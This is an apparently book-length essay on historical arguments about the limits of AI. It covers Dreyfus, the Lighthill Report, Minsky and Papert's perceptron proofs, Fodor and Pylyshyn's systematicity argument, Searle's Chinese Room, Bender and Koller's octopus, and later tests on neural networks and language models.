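Dreyfus's best technical point was about the growth of search, and the British government's advisers took it up five years after Papert's draft. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

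Lighthill approved of research on practical automation and computer models of the nervous system. He doubted the value of a third kind of work, which he called "building robots" and which was supposed to link the other two. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, a main reason was the "combinatorial explosion". Papert's rough averages for the number of legal moves, 30 in chess and 7 in checkers, illustrate the problem. Looking six moves ahead means considering 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers but 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. Each further move in chess multiplies the work by 30. General search methods therefore soon became too slow, and programs succeeded only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem.

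The report led to a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council itself, according to the archive that now hosts the work by Lighthill and colleagues. This loss of confidence lasted almost ten years. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major effort came only in September 1982, with a meeting whose proposals became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing research programme.

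In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, which was to study how information and problem solving are structured, whether in people or in machines. But he admitted that some colleagues had been too optimistic about general methods. Lighthill had complained that chess programs were still no better than experienced amateurs. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would improve by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the leading program that year.

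One of the three things that eventually overcame the obstacle was a better way of searching, which researchers had known since the late 1950s. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that another move lets the opponent win its queen, it can reject that move without examining the opponent's other replies. In the best case, this reduces the 729 million sequences to about 54,000, and the program still picks the same move. Dreyfus had written that every known heuristic either threw out some good moves or left the risk of exponential growth. He was correct, since the number of sequences to examine still grows exponentially, only more slowly. But slower growth was enough once computers became much faster. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov.

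The last improvement was learning. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had written down a good way of judging who was ahead. AlphaGo's networks learned one. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It then beat a leading conventional program without losing a game in 100, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Lighthill had been disappointed that machines needed people to supply detailed knowledge. This was a real limit of one method, and the networks overcame it by learning that knowledge instead.

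### What chess and go reveal about intuition

Like Dreyfus, McCarthy believed that master-level chess would take more than better searching. He thought programs would also have to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". Deep Blue proved both men wrong. It used chess knowledge that people had programmed into it, but it reached the top mainly by searching on such an enormous scale that it could win without zeroing in on the right part of the board.

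This shows that a machine can succeed at chess without intuition, but Dreyfus may well be right about how people play. Kasparov won one of his six games against Deep Blue in 1997 and drew three, although he could consider only a tiny fraction of the positions it examined. Something must have directed him to the moves worth considering.

Go provides better evidence about whether a machine can have a similar ability. The AlphaGo network that suggested moves could also play without search, by choosing the move it rated highest. That way it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulated games before each move. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind did the same for chess. Their network played online blitz against people at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. It had learned from positions scored by a program that did search, so the counting out took place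 before the game, as much of a grandmaster's does, in a sense, during years of practice.

The complete AlphaGo system closely resembles Dreyfus's description of a human player. One part picks out a few promising moves, and another works through what could follow from each. Dreyfus had suggested combining the two processes, but he expected a person to pick out the moves and the computer only to work through them.

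Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's paper often right, and "right for the right reasons". They credit him with seeing how differently people and programs worked and how much trouble ambiguity would cause. They fault him for not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods, and they list what digital machines could do by 2014, including beating everyone at chess and translating most passages understandably. Their praise fits language better than chess. Dreyfus blamed the weakness of chess programs on their lack of global awareness, but Mac Hack and Deep Blue played better without it. Language programs that relied on grammar and dictionaries did fail for much the reason he gave, which was that context supplies more cues than anyone can list.

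### Neural networks and the two halves of his claim

Dreyfus became more hopeful about AI when interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed them as a way to produce skilled behaviour without first finding a theory of the skill. They still doubted that a network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and they thought people settle on the same ones because they have similar needs, emotions and bodies. In their view, a network would have to share these too if it was to learn from its own experience as people do.

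Language models are evidence against the strong form of this doubt, because they have no bodies yet usually apply a word or an instruction to new cases as a person would. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired some human ways of generalising second-hand. The doubt still has some basis, since a change to a photograph too slight for people to see can make a network mistake one object for another.

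Many people now see the success of neural networks as proof that Dreyfus was right about rules, and for language and vision he largely was. Researchers spent decades trying to write down what people know about words and objects, but the systems that finally worked learned it from examples. Nobody has proved that hand-written rules could never do these tasks, but few people still try. In checkers and chess, though, programs with hand-written rules reached champion level, so his claim does not hold for all intelligent activity.

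The success of networks also depends on a distinction between hand-written rules and the operations a computer performs, which Dreyfus did not make consistently. He objected to more than hand-written rules, denying that anyone could reduce intelligent behaviour, even approximately, to "discrete and determinate operations". A neural network on a digital computer consists entirely of such operations. Each step is an exact multiplication or addition, although no step corresponds to a rule such as "if the box is large, the pen is a playpen". In Turing's terms, the network has complete laws of behaviour but no complete rules of conduct. In 1968 Papert described a similar case, in which a sealed computer sorts cubes into two piles and an observer who fails to find its criterion exclaims that "computers cannot be simulated by programs".

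Dreyfus was therefore wrong about digital computers. He had allowed for a digital machine that simulates a device of another kind, and a defender could argue that a neural network is a simulated brain. He had also quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network. But both men expected such a computer to require new hardware, and Dreyfus dismissed simulation as impossible in practice because nobody could write or solve the brain's equations. Neural networks needed neither new hardware nor those equations, because their units are far simpler than nerve cells and ordinary digital chips can run billions of them.

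It is harder to say whether such a network has the three abilities. A 1973 review of Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books identified the difficulty, arguing that telling the essential from the inessential is part of solving a complex problem, so saying that machines cannot do it only repeats the claim that they cannot solve such problems. If zeroing in is just the ability to find a promising approach, AlphaGo has it. But zeroing in may instead be an experience, in which the chessboard seems to rearrange itself around the undefended rook. A machine might never have that experience, but Dreyfus gave no reason to think it would need the experience to find the rook.

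## Minsky and Papert in 1969, Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988: the limits of neural networks

When Seymour Papert defended AI against Dreyfus in 1968, he was also working with Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, on an objection to the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. In their 1969 book, they proved that perceptrons fail at some simple-looking tasks. In 1988, after neural networks had become popular again, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain how people put thoughts together. Both objections concern the limits of one method, since all four critics thought that computers working with explicit symbols could do what the networks could not.

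### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron, presented it to the press in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and it answered correctly in 97 of 100 trials. But it classified patterns by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size in random positions.

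The machine Rosenblatt's team then built had 400 inputs in a 20-by-20 grid, called the retina. Fixed wires connected these to 512 detectors, each receiving signals from at most 40 inputs. The detectors fed eight output units, and only the weights on these last connections could change. Whenever an output was wrong, the training procedure adjusted its weights. Rosenblatt's group proved that if any setting of the weights gives the right answer on every example, this procedure will find one, but the proof does not show which tasks have such a setting.

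### Why one unit cannot compute "exactly one"

Consider a single unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The unit multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and turns on if the sum is greater than a threshold *θ*. We want it to turn on when exactly one input is on, a function that logicians call "exclusive or" or XOR. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

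- Both inputs off, so the unit must stay off: 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first input on, so the unit must turn on: *w*₁ > *θ*
- Only the second input on, so the unit must turn on: *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both inputs on, so the unit must stay off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Because *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so no amount of training can find one.

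One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Engineers call it a hidden unit because it has no direct contact with the outside world. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, plus the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

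| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

Researchers already knew by 1961 that hidden units could do this. What they lacked was a good way to train them.

### Parity and connectedness

The general results in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) concern the detectors. If a detector can do anything, a perceptron can compute anything, because one detector can do the whole job and the output unit can pass on its answer. Minsky and Papert therefore assumed that each detector sees only a small part of the retina, and asked which judgements about the whole picture can be made by a weighted vote of such detectors.

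One such judgement is parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity requires at least one detector that sees the whole retina, however many detectors there are. This defeats the purpose of combining local evidence.

Another is connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each detector sees only a small circle, and take a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any detector to see both. The figure is drawn so that a change at either end alone joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron must score the original below its threshold and the figure with either single change above it. Each detector sees at most one of the changes, so their effects on the score add up. The figure with both changes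 therefore scores even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. The contradiction is the same as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Limiting how many points a detector examines, rather than how far apart they are, does not help much. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would each have to examine many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program can answer the question with very little memory by working through the figure step by step.

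Perceptrons do better on some tasks that look just as hard, such as detecting whether a figure has a dent or a hole. A figure has one if a point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it, so detectors that each cover three points are enough.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and say whether it has an odd number of dots. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, Rosenblatt's main interest, but a weaker one of the perceptron as a general thinking machine, because people can count the dots if they have to.

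### What they proved and what they guessed

The theorems cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights and detectors that each depend on a limited part of the input. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers. They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. They were less guarded in a 1971 report to their funders. They admitted that almost nothing was known about machines with a hidden layer, but believed that these could "do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one whose detectors each depend on only a few points.

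A simple construction shows that this belief was wrong. A network can compute the parity of *n* points with *n* hidden units, each connected to the whole retina. The first unit turns on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their connections to the output unit have weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If three points are black, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are, it is 0. The network gets parity right for every picture. This does not contradict the parity theorem, because the hidden units are connected to every point.

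### How far the book killed the research

Minsky later took credit for ending perceptron research. He told an interviewer in 1981 that thousands of papers had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those", and that ten years then passed without a significant one. Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found that most of the damage came before the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had trouble training networks with several layers and turned to signal processing in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and moved to symbolic AI, where it built a mobile robot called Shakey.

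Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. The Office of Naval Research usually gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Navy office, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, and Block's review remained the only substantial reply from his side.

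Minsky and Papert were influential before their book came out in 1969, because their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and Minsky advised the Stanford Research Institute group. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" and says they wrote the book partly to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications. But he also maintains that more than half the book was about things perceptrons can do, and that readers took it to prove far more than it did.

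In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran calls Minsky and Papert's book the "last push" in a dispute that symbolic AI was already winning. The dates fit this account, although much of his evidence comes from interviews with rivals some twenty years later. He argues that the belief that the proofs had ruled out neural networks resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its acceptance as the legitimate approach. He goes too far when he says that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling. The proofs are compelling for the machines they cover, though they gave no reason to abandon other machines.

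### Backpropagation

Hidden units were hard to train because it was difficult to work out which of them had caused an error. Training examples show what the network's output should be, but not what each hidden unit should do. A sharp threshold makes the problem harder, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the unit's output and occasionally flips it.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution called backpropagation, earlier versions of which had attracted little notice. They replaced the threshold with a smooth curve *f*, so that every small change in a weight changes the output slightly. Training then takes four steps:

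1. Run an example through the network and record each unit's total input, *s*, and its output, *y* = *f*(*s*).
2. For each output unit *k*, multiply its error by the slope of the curve at that point: *δₖ* = (target − *yₖ*) × *f* ′(*sₖ*).
3. For each hidden unit *j*, add up the values of *δ* for the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and multiply the result by the slope: *δⱼ* = *f* ′(*sⱼ*) × Σ *wⱼₖδₖ*.
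4. Change the weight from each unit *i* to each unit *j* by a small multiple of *yᵢδⱼ*.

A hidden unit is therefore assigned a large share of the error if it has strong connections to units with large errors. The same rule works backwards through any number of layers. Each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Backpropagation can get stuck where every small change to the weights increases the error, even though better weights exist. Rumelhart and his colleagues had no proof that the method avoids this, but in their experiments it led to a solution "in virtually every case". A network with one hidden unit learned XOR after 2,232 presentations of training examples, and another network learned parity for four inputs after 45,200. They concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

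In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked whether 45,200 trials for four inputs was "a good result or a bad result" and answered that nobody could tell without a theory of why it took so many. They described backpropagation as another form of hill climbing, a technique they said had always worked on small problems and almost always become impractical on large ones. Papert wanted researchers to ask which tasks networks were good for instead of whether networks were good.

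Minsky and Papert were right that nobody had a theory, and mathematicians still cannot predict exactly what a large network will learn. But they were wrong about whether learning would work in large networks. Backpropagation already worked on a modest practical task in 1986, when a network called NETtalk learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95% accuracy on its 1,024 training words and 78% on new text from the same speaker, though a commercial program with hand-written rules did better. The language models of the 2020s have hundreds of billions of weights, which developers set using descendants of backpropagation. Minsky gave part of the explanation when he told Olazaran that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, whereas by the late 1980s a million was "not so bad".

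### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

The revival of neural networks raised the question of whether the mind works like one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that it does not. Their main argument starts from the observation that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and thought that a theory of the mind should explain why it always holds.

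Symbolic theories can explain why a mind that can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Both thoughts consist of the same symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a different order, so a mind that can build one has everything it needs to build the other. A network need not have both abilities. An engineer could wire one that has a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", or train one on examples that teach only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that what a network learns depends on the statistics of its training. If it learns to infer "A" from "A and B", it does so because the two went together in its examples, not because one is a part of the other.

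Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to carry out the operations of a symbol system, as transistors are in a computer. But they said that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. This makes their argument hard to refute by experiment, because a network that behaves unsystematically supports it, and they can say that one that behaves systematically has implemented a symbol system.

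Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, took a middle position. In his networks, a thought is a pattern of activity across many units. The thought has parts, but the parts vary with context. For example, the pattern for coffee in "cup with coffee" differs from the pattern for coffee elsewhere. He thought such patterns could account for systematic thought without fixed symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability to form endlessly many thoughts. A conventional computer can be given more memory without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland doubted that people have this unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow the rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat,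 which can be extended forever. Their point about memory was fair for the networks of 1988. It applies less well to a language model, which uses the same weights on short and long texts and can read back what it has written, much as a conventional computer uses its memory.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They devised a small artificial language called SCAN, with about 20,000 commands such as "walk twice and turn left", each standing for a sequence of actions. They trained networks on some of the commands and tested the networks on the rest.

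When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best networks got more than 99% of the others right. They then trained the networks on "jump" only on its own, along with every kind of combination for the other verbs. A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns "jump" can immediately carry out "jump twice". The best network got only about 1% of the new combinations right. When they did the same with "turn left", the score was about 90%, probably because many other training commands included that action. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

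Fodor and Pylyshyn's account would lead us to expect these results, because success depended on the statistics of the examples. But the results show only that networks trained in this way are unsystematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard type of network but changed the training. They gave the network a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules, so that it could succeed only by working out the meanings from a few examples and recombining them.

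The network took the same test as 25 people, who each saw 14 examples in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as "repeat three times", and then had to interpret new phrases. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake. A network trained this way had an error rate below 1% on the "jump" test. It still failed completely when the answers had to be longer than those in training, so practice at recombining words had not made it productive.

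### Composition in large language models

Large language models are trained on so many sentences that it is hard to find a combination of words that is new to them. They have no trouble with John and Mary in either order when both names are in the prompt, but they are less flexible with facts learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but, given the parent, could name the celebrity child in only 33%. This is probably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" far more often than the reverse. A system that stored the fact as a relation between two symbols could answer both questions equally well.

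Other experiments have found models combining separate facts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found internal activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this with the activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using a replaceable intermediate step, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a part.

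Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far this ability goes when models cannot write out their reasoning. One of his two-step questions was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got about 60% of two-step questions and about a third of three-step questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

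Models that are allowed to write out their steps can go much further, as the Riemann proof showed. But Lean, which checked that proof, is a symbol system, and it rejects faulty steps so that the model can try again. Fodor could fairly say that part of the reliability comes from the kind of machine he favoured.

### A theorem, a guess and a demand

Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold. Engineers avoided the limits they describe by building networks that the proofs do not cover, with trained hidden layers that can draw on the whole input. Minsky and Papert had only guessed about such networks, and the guess turned out to be wrong. Readers who treated it as proven made a mistake that is also easy to make with current mathematical arguments against general AI.

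Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a guarantee is harder to judge. They were right about networks trained on a narrow set of examples, as the networks' failure on the "jump" test showed. Different training removed most of that failure, so they were wrong about the limits of what networks can learn. But they wanted an explanation of why human thought has to be systematic, and test scores can't provide one, because a network that passes every test might still have turned out not to be systematic.

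Symbols probably don't meet this demand either. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so symbols don't guarantee systematicity unless the rules are also of the right kind. People aren't perfectly systematic either, at least on Lake and Baroni's puzzles. If evolution and experience make people mostly systematic without guaranteeing it, training may do the same for a network.

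## Searle in 1980: a program can perform without understanding

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that a network of the wrong kind could be identified by its failure at some task. Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon whose views on speech influenced Turing's choice of test, wanted more than success. In a lecture in June 1949, he said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of what it had thought and felt, and knew that it had written it. He did not think it was enough for a machine to signal pleasure or grief, since anyone could build one that did.

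Turing answered that this standard, under which we can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, would make us doubt that other people think too. He wrote that we avoid this problem in daily life by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. Asked why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", it says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if its answers went on like this.

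Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who only wants good grounds, because we have more evidence about other people than their conversation. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so we can doubt the machine without doubting other people. Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before finding out how machines would do in his game.

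### The Chinese Room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, turned Jefferson's complaint into an argument in 1980. His immediate target was a group of programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The programs could answer that he had not eaten it, although that detail is not in the story, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the story.

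Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in symbols. He finds the shapes in the book, follows the instructions and passes other symbols out. Unknown to him, the slips are questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. One can set out the argument in four steps:

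1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs that program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run it by hand, with the rule book as the program.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program, whatever the program is, is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later stated the idea behind step 3 in general terms. A program works on the shapes of symbols, and no amount of that work adds up to a mind's grasp of what the symbols mean. He still held that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as one, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might understand too.

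The argument depends on the room's answers being perfect. If they were poor, a defender of AI could say that Searle had been given a bad program. A computer that fooled every Chinese speaker would therefore be the machine he described, and he would have no reason to change his mind.

### The systems and robot replies

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the book and the notes he makes. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the steps in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

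His opponents can reply that a man who had memorised such a book would have in his head a process that discusses Chinese poetry and remembers last week's conversation. His own inability to understand Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in his head understands it. Searle thought this reply was absurd and complained that it assumed what it had to prove. But his own argument assumed that he would know about any understanding going on inside him.

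The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the world, and that the computer's symbols would come to mean something if it were put in a robot that could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that a program alone is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are still only shapes.

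Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. That is true, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers to sums. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and the story of the room doesn't settle it. As Armstrong and colleagues note, the argument works only for readers who trust their intuitions about the room as a guide to programs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called it an "intuition pump" for that reason. Few people have reliable intuitions about a room operating at the scale of a real program. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, needs about 800 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, a man in a room would take some 25,000 years to produce the first word or part of a word. This slowness does not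 refute Searle, since a slow run of a program is still a run.

### Forecasts from an argument that makes none

Armstrong and colleagues extracted three forecasts from Searle's paper, all from side remarks rather than the thought experiment itself. In one such remark, Searle attacks John McCarthy's statement that even thermostats can have beliefs.

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AI.
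2. Supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) rated the forecasts about philosophy and symbolic AI as correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI as proof. It considered the forecast about brain-like components too early to judge. The rating for symbolic AI is fair, but the rating for philosophy is generous, because engineers replaced hand-written symbols with networks that learn from data without first having to work out what understanding is.

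Since then, ordinary digital computers have passed the Turing test, which counts against the forecast about components. Neural networks borrow an idea from the brain, but Searle had already said that even an exact simulation of a brain's nerve cells would not understand. However, the forecast assumed that other things were equal, and they never were, because no team tried to pass the test with brain-like hardware and a similar budget.

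None of this strengthens or weakens the Chinese Room argument. Armstrong and colleagues themselves say that the decline of symbolic AI does not vindicate Searle, and his argument applies equally to a neural network because he could also do its calculations by hand.

### An octopus on the cable

Forty years after Searle, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument in *Climbing towards NLU*, but unlike him, they made a prediction that could prove wrong. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

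The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it replies with something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller use this story to make two claims. The first, about meaning, is that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn what the language means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which always involves something outside language. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads this claim as true by definition. If understanding requires a link to something outside the text,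 a system with only text lacks it, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Their other claim is about tasks. Searle had granted his room perfect answers, but Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. People keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The paper contains five tests:

- **The catapult.** Comment on A's instructions and suggest improvements.
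- **The bear.** Tell someone with a few sticks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller tried this on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. One of its replies was to place the sticks over your head so that your heart stops and you feel no fear.
- **The sum.** Complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 offered seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They thought the problem beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.
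- **The program.** Learn from Java code alone, with no examples of what the programs do, and then work out a program's output.
- **The photograph.** Learn from English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photos, and then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

They called the tests with the program and the photograph ridiculous because the training leaves out what the learner needs, and they said this was their point.

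### How later models do on the tests

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was the first to fail. In May 2020, weeks before the conference where they presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a pure language model in their sense. Given some solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also points to small networks that other researchers had trained to add whole numbers.

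Leading chatbots now give ordinary wilderness advice about the bear, discuss the tension in a catapult's ropes, and answer questions about photographs. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 predicted the correct output of short Python functions about 81% of the time when it could write down its reasoning.

These successes are weaker evidence than the sum because chatbots, unlike the octopus, now learn from more than form. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, captioned pictures and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller had said that their argument does not cover such systems. The training text also includes plenty of advice about bears, and by now probably the octopus paper too. Nobody has run the photograph test as Bender and Koller described it.

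Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how much a learner can infer if it prefers simple explanations. Kepler could not touch the planets and worked largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, yet he found the shape of the planets' orbits. An octopus might likewise notice that certain words follow the tides. Bender and Koller came close to this point themselves when they conceded that the Java code on the internet includes tests that specify what a program should return. They replied that developers would have to equip a learner to recognise such tests. GPT-3 could use the sums in its training text without that help from its developers.

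By 2020 some programs had begun to translate after learning from separate texts in two languages, without any paired examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as programs trained on paired examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answered that their argument would then have a consequence some might find surprising, that accurate translation does not require understanding. This answer is consistent, but it also means that a success that might have counted against their claim about meaning would only have shortened the list of tasks that need meaning.

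### Bender's position in 2026

Emily Bender has not changed her position. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping chatbots with protein-folding programs lets sellers use the chatbots' apparent intelligence to make everything else seem intelligent. Chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, she writes, but at a fundamental level they too only manipulate linguistic form.

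Bender's best point is that readers use what they know about a writer to work out what he or she must have meant, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words. To do this they have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex, even with a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, found that his own secretary wanted him to leave the room while she talked to it. A fluent answer is therefore poor evidence of understanding, because the reader may have supplied the understanding. Bender also objects that claims about what models can do rest on specific, limited tests, and she wants developers to test their systems severely before anyone uses them.

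That is good advice, and it would have helped the early enthusiasts too. But the reader's generosity cannot explain every success, because the program that checked the Riemann proof rejects any step that does not follow. And "it only manipulates form" describes how a system works without identifying any task it cannot do. When Bender and Koller did name such tasks, they had to add a guess about what could be learned from form, and their guess about arithmetic proved wrong within a year.

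### A board inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what it has learned. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a single move can change many squares, a written record of the moves does not show the position.

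Li and colleagues trained a network only on such records, written in a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. They gave it no information about the board, such as that C4 lies next to C5, or about discs changing colour. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorising, they trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%.

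Next they looked for a representation of the board inside the Othello network. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the Othello network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The error rate was about 26% when the same kind of probe was trained on an Othello network with random weights, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

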